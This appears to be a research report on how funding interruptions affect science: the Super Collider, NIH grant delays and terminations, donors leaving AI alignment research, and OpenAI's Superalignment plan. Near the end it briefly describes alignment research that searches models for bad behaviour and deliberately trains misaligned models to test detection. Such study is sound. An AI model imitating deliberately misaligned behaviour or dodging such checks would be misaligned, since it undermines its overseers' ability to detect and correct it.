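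Riordan concludes that the SSC was too large for one country, and that a 20 TeV machine, or a smaller one at Fermilab, would probably have survived. The claim about survival is plausible but impossible to check. The LHC differed from the SSC in size, site, managers, funding and governance all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these saved it. The LHC also benefited from having no rival after 1993, which was not CERN's doing. Opponents of the SSC could always point to a cheaper machine in Europe while the SSC was under construction, but anyone who wanted to cancel the LHC after 1993 had to accept that nobody would look for the Higgs boson at those energies for a long time. CERN's system was also slow, taking twelve years to get from its first plans for the LHC to final approval.

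Even so, the LHC would probably not have survived its 2001 cost overrun if it had needed a majority in the House of Representatives that summer. The two comparisons suggest that cost growth and poor management endangered the SSC mainly because the project had to win a new vote every year and had few allies outside Texas and Louisiana, where a company was preparing to make its magnets.

### After the cancellation

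The federal government had spent about $1.6 billion on the SSC and Texas about $400 million. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) reports that by March 1994 the Department of Energy expected to spend another $568 million on closing the project, and that Texas was demanding a refund of $539 million. Contractors had finished about 23 km of the main tunnel, 17 access shafts and several buildings. The government had bought 16,000 acres and nearly 200 homes. Most of this was useless for anything else. A Texas company bought some of the equipment, and a chemical manufacturer eventually took over the site.

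Between Thanksgiving and Christmas, nearly 2,000 scientists and staff received termination notices. Fermilab's director planned to hire 18 of the SSC's 150 particle physicists. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* cites a 1994 survey by *Science* in which about half of the SSC's scientists had left physics, some for finance. A committee advising Texas had recommended keeping as few as 100 key people, for $20–30 million a year, so that some staff would still know how to use the magnet laboratories and computers. It warned that the chance to keep them would last only a few months.

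American particle physics recovered better than many people expected in 1993, mostly by shifting its work to the LHC in Geneva. The United States contributed to the collider, and American physicists took part in discovering the Higgs boson there. One physicist quoted by Scientific American calculates that the SSC would have produced about half as many Higgs bosons as the LHC, still enough to discover the particle. The SSC was then planned for completion in about 2002, so it might have found the Higgs several years before CERN did. It would also have reached energies that the LHC cannot, though nobody knows whether there was anything to find at those energies.

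The money saved by cancelling the collider did not go to other sciences. Hardly any was saved in 1994, because the project's entire $640 million went towards closing it. *October 1993*, a retrospective by the American Physical Society, concludes that funding for other areas of physics did not rise as a result of the cancellation. Magnetic fusion, which the Department of Energy also funded, lost about a third of its budget in 1996.

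## What has been measured about interrupted funding, 1998–2026

The histories of AI, fusion and the Superconducting Super Collider show how programmes lose funding. They are weaker evidence of how much damage this usually does, because nobody can observe the same programme with uninterrupted funding. Economists have tried to measure the damage by comparing many laboratories that lost funding with similar ones that kept it. Most of this work is about American biomedical research, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds tens of thousands of grants and publishes records of them.

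### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled NIH's budget from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. It then almost froze the budget, and inflation reduced its real value. During the boom, academic medical centres grew and hired many young researchers on "soft money", meaning their salaries depended on winning grants. After 2003, more applicants competed for a limited number of grants and jobs.

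Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, drew on the experience of the NIH doubling when business and academic groups were asking for similar funding increases in other fields. President Bush had proposed doubling the budgets of selected physical science agencies over ten years. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the NIH doubling did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research and that it made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

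The harm to young researchers follows largely from the way the agency pays for grants. Suppose every grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year, and the agency pays for each year out of that year's budget. A steady budget of 100 units then supports 100 grants, of which 25 are new each year. If the budget grows by 15% a year for five years and then stops growing, the numbers change like this:

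| Year | Budget | Already committed to older grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| 4 | 175 | 127 | 48 |
| 5 | 201 | 135 | 66 |
| 6 (flat) | 201 | 159 | 42 |

The number of new grants falls by 36% in the sixth year without any budget cut, because the agency is still paying for all the grants it started during the boom. If applications had doubled along with the budget, from 100 to 200 a year, the success rate would rise from 25% before the boom to 33% in its last year, then fall to 21% the year after. In practice, the squeeze probably lasts longer, because students who start doctorates during the boom apply for their first grants years after it ends, and inflation keeps raising the cost of each grant.

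Established scientists are partly protected, since NIH normally continues the grants they already hold. A young researcher in a temporary post has to win a first grant within a few years or leave. The boom still did some good in this example, because the agency makes 42 new grants in the sixth year, up from 25 before the boom. But universities had been hiring as if the growth would continue.

The doubling is a single episode at one agency, with no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these young researchers would have struggled anyway.

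### Laboratories whose renewals came late

Delayed renewals provide much better evidence. The R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, lasts four or five years, after which the scientist can apply to renew it. Sometimes NIH approves the renewal but the new money starts late, for instance because Congress has not passed a budget and the agency is holding money back. A government shutdown in fiscal year 1996 also delayed funding by postponing review meetings.

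*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compares laboratories that waited more than 30 days for their renewed funding with laboratories that did not, using financial records of 31 universities from various years between 2001 and 2018. Every laboratory got its renewal within the same fiscal year, so the results show the effect of a funding gap alone.

Among laboratories with only one R01, those with a funding gap spent 52% less than those without one over sixteen months, starting three months before the old grant ran out. The shortfall equalled about eight months of normal spending. In the worst month they spent 96% less, and they needed about nine months after the expiry date to catch up. Payments to staff and purchases of equipment and services both fell by more than 90% at their lowest, and purchases recovered more slowly. Part of the early difference may have arisen because laboratories that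 knew their renewal was coming could start spending it in advance.

Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady through the funding gap. They still paid somewhat fewer employees, perhaps because lab heads were reluctant to commit to salaries before they knew the funding outcome.

Tham also estimated the effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether there was one. This is not good evidence that gaps are harmless, since papers appear long after the work and reflect only part of it. The study has two other weaknesses. Funding delays are not random, and NIH may hurry the projects it thinks best. The records also omit money that universities spent from their own funds, although an administrator told Tham that such money was harder to get for salaries than for other costs.

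Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the staff of these laboratories by linking university payments to American tax and earnings records for about 4,200 people in some 600 single-grant laboratories. A funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a person was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. With about seven people per laboratory, this comes to about one extra departure from the American workforce for every five interrupted laboratories.

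About half of those extra people seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their peers in laboratories without a funding gap. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers did worst. Tham and colleagues found no such effects in laboratories with several grants.

Most staff stayed in the American workforce, but even a difference of three percentage points matters because it came from a delay in paying laboratories whose work NIH had reviewed and decided to keep funding. Differences in quality between the two groups could explain some of the result, but they are less likely to explain why it disappears when a laboratory has another grant.

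### When a whole field loses money

Unlike a late renewal at one laboratory, a cut to a whole field also affects everyone who might have hired that laboratory's staff. Babina, He and colleagues studied large, temporary falls in federal funding for narrow fields in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, linking grants at 22 universities to patents, publications and census records of people's careers. They chose temporary falls specific to one field because a lasting decline might only mean that the field had run out of good ideas.

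After a fall in federal funding, the affected researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies. The lost publications tended to be of higher quality and closer to basic research. Patenting rose because private funders replaced some of the federal money, and companies are more likely than governments to want ownership of the results. The researchers were redirected to work more useful to their new sponsors, much as Stanford Research Institute staff moved from robots to expert systems in the 1970s. The main weakness of these results is that they depend on companies wanting the work, and a field with no commercial sponsor might shrink instead.

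### The terminations of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration began terminating and freezing large numbers of grants at NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Most counts of these grants come from the website Grant Witness. Its leader, Scott Delaney, had lost his research funding and his job at Harvard, and he runs the site on philanthropic money, according to Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* (2026).

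The published totals differ widely because they count different things. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts terminations in roughly the first six months. The site's own updates, *NIH data updates* (Scott and Ross, 2026) and *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026), separate the money that was unspent when the government first interrupted a grant from the money still missing.

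| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | February–August 2025 | NIH grants terminated | 2,291, with $2.45 billion unspent |
| Oliveira and colleagues | February–August 2025 | Further NIH grants frozen | 1,534 |
| Times Higher Education | March 2026 | Grants terminated or frozen at any time | Over 5,400 at NIH, almost 2,000 at NSF |
| Congressional Research Service | April 2026 | NIH grants terminated | 1,392, with $539 million unspent |
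| Scott and Ross | June 2026 | Unspent money in all NIH grants ever interrupted | $7.53 billion |
| Scott and Ross | June 2026 | Unspent money in NIH grants still terminated or frozen | $530 million |
| Scott | June 2026 | Unspent money in NSF grants still terminated | $762 million |

The Congressional Research Service figure is close to the amount still missing in June, so it probably leaves out most of the grants that NIH had reinstated. By June 2026, grants that were running again accounted for about 93% of the interrupted NIH money. The recovery looks smaller when measured by the number of grants. An analysis by *Nature*, quoted by Times Higher Education, found that around 2,600 grants at the two agencies, about a third of those interrupted, were still frozen or cancelled in January. NSF was also starting a new round of terminations in June.

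Much of the recovery came through the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that hundreds of the NIH terminations were "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore some of the grants, as Waldman reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (2025). Congress also helped by rejecting requests to cut NIH's budget by nearly 40% and NSF's by more than half.

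Grantees describe a smaller recovery than the dollar totals suggest. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) cites the news site STAT's survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees, in which 35% reported that all their lost funding had returned, 26% that some had, and 27% that none had. Grantees still waiting for their money may have been more willing to answer.

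NIH spent its full budget in both years, but often late. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), by the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that a six-week government shutdown delayed the start of fiscal year 2026. By the end of March, NIH had made 54% fewer new and competing awards than at the same point in 2024. It then caught up and finished the year 2% behind. A yearly total would therefore miss most of the disruption, and Tham's results suggest that a funding gap of a few months is enough to cause staff losses.

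The total number of NIH grants, including yearly continuations, fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. This drop probably exaggerates the loss of research. New and competing awards account for only about 300 of the 7,400 difference, and projects that NIH pays for in full at the start no longer need another award every year. However, new and competing awards did fall by 19% in 2025.

### The first measured effects

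Nobody has yet tracked the staff of the terminated projects as Tham and colleagues tracked people through funding delays. The evidence so far is mainly surveys and descriptions of who lost grants.

Oliveira and colleagues' figures do not establish their conclusion that the terminations fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers. Full professors held 1,044 of the 2,291 grants, and the study does not compare the terminated grants with all the grants NIH was funding. The abstract also states that women's grants had a larger share of their money unspent, but the paper's table gives 42% for women and 52% for men. Even if the terminations did not fall disproportionately on early-career researchers, each one may well have harmed them more, since they are less likely to have another grant.

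By their count, Harvard and the University of California system together had 1,122 of the terminated grants, almost half. For a scientist at either place, a second NIH grant gave much less protection than it had in Tham's data, because the government could stop both grants at once.

Universities also cut back before they knew how much they would lose. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* reports that the University of Pennsylvania announced a hiring freeze and a 5% cut in costs other than pay on March 10, 2025, and that the University of California froze hiring nine days later. People who lost a job in one laboratory therefore had fewer others to apply to, whereas in the years Tham studied, most laboratories around an interrupted one still had funding.

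In a nationwide survey, more than a quarter of researchers had laid off laboratory members and more than two in five had cancelled research, according to a summary by the Partnership to End Addiction. In a *Boston Globe* survey of NIH grantees in Massachusetts, one-third of the 367 respondents had laid off workers and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. But MassINC Polling Group's *MPG partners with The Boston Globe to survey NIH grantees in Massachusetts* shows that the pollsters had emailed nearly 4,000 scientists. If none of the nonrespondents had laid anyone off, the share of all those emailed who had done so would be about 3%.

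Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had expected to six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These are intentions, and people who talk of leaving often stay. The delays in Tham's data caused only an extra 3% of staff to leave the American workforce. The current interruptions are much larger, so the eventual share could be well above 3%, but nothing measured so far shows that it will reach 21%.

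Work does not resume immediately when a grant is restored. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes the freezes, appeals and reinstatements that doctoral students went through after NIH terminated their fellowships as prolonged uncertainty. Delaney told Times Higher Education in March 2026 that thousands of people were probably out of jobs, although many people were saying that science funding had been restored.

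Scientists may also avoid subjects the government dislikes, even when their grants have not been terminated. *Science under Threat* (2026) compared American economists with British ones after the start of 2025. Output fell more for papers on gender, race and ethnicity than for other papers, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study has no data on individual grant terminations, so it cannot separate the effect of lost funding from that of caution.

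Arthur Daemmrich, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, thinks some of the criticism of the administration is "a little extreme", because every administration sets new priorities and the system has always disappointed many good applicants. But he agrees that changing priorities this quickly is very disruptive. According to the legal record, earlier administrations had hardly ever stopped NIH grants midway, which supports his point about disruption more than his view that some of the criticism is extreme.

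### Is there a base rate for cancellation?

Although NIH supports many grants, their average termination rate is a poor guide for planners because nearly all the terminations came in 2025. NIH terminated about five grants between 2012 and January 2025, then 2,291 in about six months of 2025. If it supported about 64,000 grants a year throughout, the rate was fewer than one in 160,000 a year in the first period and 3.6% in the second. The average over all fourteen years is 0.26% a year, which is far too high for the first thirteen and far too low for the last.

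Large projects are harder to count. A base rate requires a list of projects drawn up before their outcomes were known, the number of years each one ran, and a rule for what counts as a cancellation. A tally of cancelled US Army weapons or NASA missions includes only the failures. A project is also easy to count twice or miss entirely when an agency drops a design and revives part of it under another name. Historians write about the fusion machines and the Super Collider because something went wrong, so those cases cannot supply a rate either.

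The Government Accountability Office's 2001 review of unfinished civilian projects would be a reasonable starting list because it included projects that were still under way, but it covers only one point in time. Lewis's figure of 62% includes survivors, but it is for government agencies rather than projects. None of these gives a usable base rate of cancellation for large research projects. Even a good count of Army or NASA cancellations would apply only loosely to basic research, because those agencies often buy equipment for a known user by a certain date.

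### Small research groups that live on donations

Tham's single-grant laboratories are the closest measured equivalent of a small nonprofit with one main donor. Both spend much of their money on people, and both may have to pay salaries while waiting for a renewal. The finding most likely to apply to nonprofits is that a group can lose staff when funding is late, even if the funder eventually agrees to pay. A nonprofit may be worse off than a university laboratory because it has no teaching posts to offer and no neighbouring laboratory that can employ someone for six months. However, it can save unrestricted donations, and a reserve of several months' expenses would cover many of the delays Tham studied.

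Having several funders should also help, provided they do not stop together. If each of two donors has a 20% chance of paying late in a given year, and their decisions are independent, both will be late in 4% of years. If the same events delay both, both will be late in 20% of years, and the second donor provides no protection. The grants at Harvard show how quickly support that looks independent can become correlated. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, told Times Higher Education that philanthropists were avoiding attention because much of their wealth depended on government contracts. He also thought no existing philanthropy could match the scale of federal research funding. Scale matters less for a group of ten people, whose whole budget one foundation could cover.

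Short grants may also change what small groups choose to study. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, most of the researchers who commented on grant length thought that grants of a couple of years encouraged short-term results and endangered long lines of work. One in the humanities compared the result to "pre-fab houses, but no cathedrals". Only one saw a benefit, which was that the pressure to produce results made people work harder. These are a small number of opinions, but they fit the loss of publications in more basic research in Babina's data. Babina's data also suggest that a group that loses its donor may survive by taking a company's money and doing work the company prefers.

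The findings on employment and pay are the least likely to apply to AI alignment research. A biologist who loses a grant-funded post may end up unemployed or on lower pay, whereas an AI researcher can often move to a company and earn more. The interruption would then harm the researcher less, but the long-term project could lose more people, which statistics on unemployment and pay would not show.

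The NIH doubling is relevant wherever donors expand a field quickly and then hold spending flat. New grants would fall less if donors paid for each grant in full at the start, because old commitments would not use up the next year's budget. But the people trained during the expansion would still need jobs.

Donation-funded groups are also much less likely than NIH grantees to get a terminated grant back. Courts could order NIH to pay its grantees, and Congress could refuse to cut the agency's budget. A private donor who does not renew a grant has usually broken no law, and the group can appeal only to other donors.

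## Donors who withdrew from alignment research, 2014–2026

Alignment research outside companies has depended mostly on gifts from people who made fortunes in technology, and for most of its history two donors mattered far more than the rest. Since 2022 several donors have stopped funding work they had supported or promised to support. Their reasons ranged from bankruptcy to a researcher's public statements, so these cases help test whether donors in this field stop mostly because the work disappoints them.

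### Two large donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began as the organisation that found grants for Good Ventures, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder). Open Philanthropy's staff judged the work and recommended grants, but Good Ventures decided whether to fund them.

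Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety since 2014 at $336 million, about 60% of the field's external funding. That averages roughly $30 million a year up to 2024, when it spent about $50 million. The yearly totals varied a lot because Open Philanthropy often paid for several years at once. In 2021, for example, it gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the same example and reports that donations from the main AI safety funds grew by about $13 million a year on average.

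The second donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which was founded in 2019 and asks part-time reviewers to recommend grants. The fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from Manifund, itself a small AI safety funder. Not all of this was for AI, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million of the $34 million given in 2025.

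Some smaller funds depended on larger donors. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 and made many small grants to individuals, got about half its money from Open Philanthropy. A researcher with grants from both therefore had much less protection against a donor withdrawing than two independent donors would normally provide.

### The FTX Future Fund

A third large donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who started the FTX Future Fund in early 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022).

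The Future Fund made 262 grants worth $132 million, or about $500,000 each (Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*). It earmarked $30 million for AI safety, about what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in an average year, so it would have become one of the field's largest donors within months of opening. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and $1.5 million for Cornell University.

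In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw more money than the exchange had. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The $132 million is therefore probably the total of grants awarded, and grantees received less.

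Even grantees that had received their money could not be sure of keeping it. US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover payments it made in the two years before it failed, if it was insolvent at the time and got nothing of comparable value in return. Charitable grants fit this description well, and every Future Fund grant was less than a year old. People at some of the funded organisations said anonymously that they feared this, and according to Transformer the bankruptcy did lead to clawbacks of Future Fund grants. A careful grantee therefore had to set money aside instead of spending it on research, which shortened the time it could keep operating even if the fund had paid its grant in full.

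FTX had also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, far more than the Future Fund gave in total. In exchange, FTX received shares that the bankruptcy administrators could later sell, whereas a nonprofit that had spent its grant on salaries had nothing to hand back.

Individual researchers seem to have been hit hard. Some academics lost promised grants, and some had to abandon their PhDs. Junior researchers had also fared worst in the biomedical laboratories that Tham and colleagues studied.

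The collapse also ended plans that depended on future grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from October 2023, estimates that the collapse reduced expected funding for "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit people far in the future, by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate covers much more than AI. Most of the money had only been promised, but people had already chosen careers and started organisations because they expected it, much as American universities hired too many young biologists while the NIH budget was doubling.

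Other donors filled some of the gap. In October 2023 the LTFF expected a shortfall of about $450,000 a month for the next six months, nearly as much as it normally gave away. It still gave $5–6 million a year through 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, could no longer hope for Future Fund money, but in 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million for it over two years. This funding made the field depend even more on Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz later said that when FTX arrived he had felt the field was finally getting several large donors, and that he worried about the lack of them again as soon as FTX was gone.

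### Good Ventures leaves several areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new ones. The cuts were less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one area. It explained that rapid growth had "stretched us too thin", because its leaders had to spend time on every new cause. It apologised to the grantees, told them the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It hoped that other donors would step in and diversify these fields' funding.

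Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping, so most of the details come from grantees. Several replied to a public question, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, later that year:

| Grantee | Work affected | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Welfare of wild animals | Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | The whole organisation (80–90% of its funding) | Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
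| Rethink Priorities | Insect welfare | Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Whether AI systems could be sentient | Some money, no long-term commitment |
| Leaf | Programmes for school students | None so far |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong and other projects | Mostly individual donors |

The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, rescued three of the animal welfare programmes, but its commitments to them run out at the end of this month. It did less for AI safety. A December 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, named it among the new donors starting to make larger grants. It once announced that it was giving AI safety $20 million a year, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened.

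Most of the work Good Ventures dropped was not alignment research. Of what it dropped, Lightcone mattered most to the field, because many alignment researchers publish and discuss their work on its websites. Lightcone said in its 2024 appeal for donations that Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund it, and that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in "almost any amount of 'rationality community building'", even where there was a strong case on other grounds. (The rationality community grew up around LessWrong and was an early source of concern about AI.) Pollock points out in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* that Lightcone's account is much more explicit than Good Ventures' own statement.

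Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that the real reason was Moskovitz's growing concern about his public image, starting around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, in his view, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided, and Habryka had lost his largest funder.

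Moskovitz publicly told some of his critics that "reputation" was too narrow a word for his concerns, because unusual grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He also objected to paying for events that gave a platform to people he loathed. He argued that a donor could not avoid these problems by letting someone else choose the grants, because the public would still hold the donor responsible. Many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting a controversial district attorney, although he had only funded a group that later backed the man.

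Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures also did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He called the boundaries of what it would not fund fuzzy and disputed a critic's broader account of them.

Lightcone survived, but with little in reserve. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations almost exactly covered the difference. Late that year it told supporters it needed about $2 million for 2026 and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

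By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to fund work on digital minds (whether AI systems deserve moral consideration), after being closed to it for a little over a year. It was also willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. A little over a year is a short time for a foundation to change its priorities, but most small groups can't pay researchers for that long without a grant.

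### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million still to spend. Its managers had decided to leave and thought donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, so they closed the fund rather than hand its name to a new team. One of them explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. AI safety had few other funders when the LTFF began, but several were now making many grants, and the managers believed they could do more good elsewhere.

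The manager also described growing friction with the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the most promising grants went to individuals, companies or policy work. These grants were legally complicated for the charity or put its reputation at risk, so the manager had started to avoid certain ones. The manager thought the charity's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

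The fund had stopped making most of its grants long before it closed. It made 100–200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. The database is sometimes updated late, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but a few missing entries would not explain a fall of around 80%.

The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly to fund people who had already applied. The rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had published no grants by November 1. Its founders expect much more philanthropic money to arrive soon and think the field has too few organisations ready to use it (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

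Researchers who want a small grant can apply elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made almost 1,300 grants, nearly all of them in 2026. These average about $7,000, while the LTFF typically gave $10,000–150,000, enough for several months of full-time research. BlueDot also offers larger grants, mainly to people changing careers or starting something new.

Small donors who relied on Giving What We Can's advice also lost two giving options at about the same time. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity could not apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to a successor with a different team and scope. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is closing a similar fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund.

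### A grant withdrawn after three days

SFF published the results of its main 2026 round on September 30, including a grant to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory behind alignment. It withdrew the recommendation on October 3, explaining that it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that its funders would not pay the rest of the grant. He had received an earlier, faster grant from the same programme. The explanation, as Manifund quotes it, does not criticise his research, and Wentworth does not seem to have replied in public.

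The round had already run into other problems. On September 9 Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs SFF's process, admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some of the reviewers. The company withheld grants from some applicants whom the reviewers had recommended. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It now asks a panel of nine outside organisations, some of them AI safety groups, for non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

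Moskovitz joined Tallinn in 2026 as SFF's second funder and provided nearly half the money for this round. SFF's reviewers help him spend his money more effectively, and applicants have a new way to reach him. But the arrangement also makes the field's two main donors less independent of each other. An applicant whom SFF rejects over conduct or reputation may now lose the chance of money from both.

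### Were these judgements of merit?

Funders can reasonably argue that declining to renew a grant is an ordinary part of their job. No grantee has a right to a second grant. Many research ideas fail, and a donor who could never stop funding a project would have to be much more cautious about starting. Merit can also depend on things other than research quality, such as whether a group behaves well or whether supporting it will make the donor's other grants harder to defend.

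This argument does not apply to the Future Fund, which stopped paying everybody regardless of their work. It applies only weakly to the LTFF, whose managers left for their own reasons.

Good Ventures explicitly denied that it was judging the work, and Moskovitz said he generally thought the dropped areas were valuable in expectation. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was partly a polite way of saying that the donors did not believe in some of those areas. If he was right, the decision was closer to a judgement of merit than the announcement suggests, but grantees could not learn from that judgement or respond to it because nobody had explained it to them.

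SFF's decision is the clearest test because Wentworth's research is unlikely to have changed between September 30 and October 3. SFF's reviewers had assessed his application over several months. The funders were judging his statements, as they were entitled to do, not whether his work might help to align AI systems.

These cases are a biased sample. A donor who stops funding a weak project rarely announces it, and the grantee has no reason to publicise it, so dramatic withdrawals are much easier to find than ordinary ones. Most unrenewed alignment grants may well have ended because the work was weak, but even a group with good results cannot assume that its main donor will stay.

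The donor's reason for withdrawing seems to have mattered less to grantees than how much warning they got and whether anyone else wanted to fund the work. Future Fund grantees had no warning. The Shrimp Welfare Project relied on Open Philanthropy for almost all its funding, but its existing grant ran until the end of 2025, which gave it about 18 months to find another donor.

None of these withdrawals is well documented as having ended an alignment agenda. Wentworth lost a grant, but he may have other support, and there is no sign that he has stopped working. Researchers who run out of money usually move to another topic or take a job at a company, and few publish their reasons. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher dropped an idea for lack of funding or because they no longer believed in it.

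Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka's team built to help new donors enter the field, is the best example of a project that stopped. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records that $370,000 of its grant that year was an "exit grant" for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Habryka says he stopped working on Lightspeed largely because of that cut. The notice gives no reason for it, so Open Philanthropy may simply have judged that the work was not worth the money. One critic of Habryka's position argued that Tallinn was the natural person to fund it, since the system mostly distributed his money.

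But donors still wanted something like Lightspeed. In July 2026 Habryka relaunched it as Lightcone Commons, with a redesigned version of its method for combining reviewers' opinions, and Moskovitz was one of the donors to the first round. Lightspeed therefore seems to have stopped for lack of money, not because it had failed. The field depended heavily on one donor at the time, and it went about three years without a tool for attracting others.

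## Alignment research inside companies and governments, 2023–2026

Researchers at AI companies depend on management rather than donors for their salaries and for time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A company can therefore interrupt a research programme without dismissing anyone, by giving the chips to another team. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team.

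### A four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team on July 5, 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, within four years. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive by 2030.

Developers usually aligned a chatbot by having people rate its answers and then training it to produce more of the kind they liked. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they can't reliably do that with a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to have it do most of the remaining work.

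First the team had to make that system trustworthy. It would use AI to help people judge work they could not check alone, and study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. Software would also search the model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. As a final test, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether these methods detected them. All of this needs a lot of computing power, especially training extra models solely for testing.

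OpenAI admitted that the plan might fail. It also set a demanding standard for success, which included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

### What 20% meant

OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team how to calculate this. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings. The table below shows how much they differ, with 100 units as the amount of computing that all the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do in a year.

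| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

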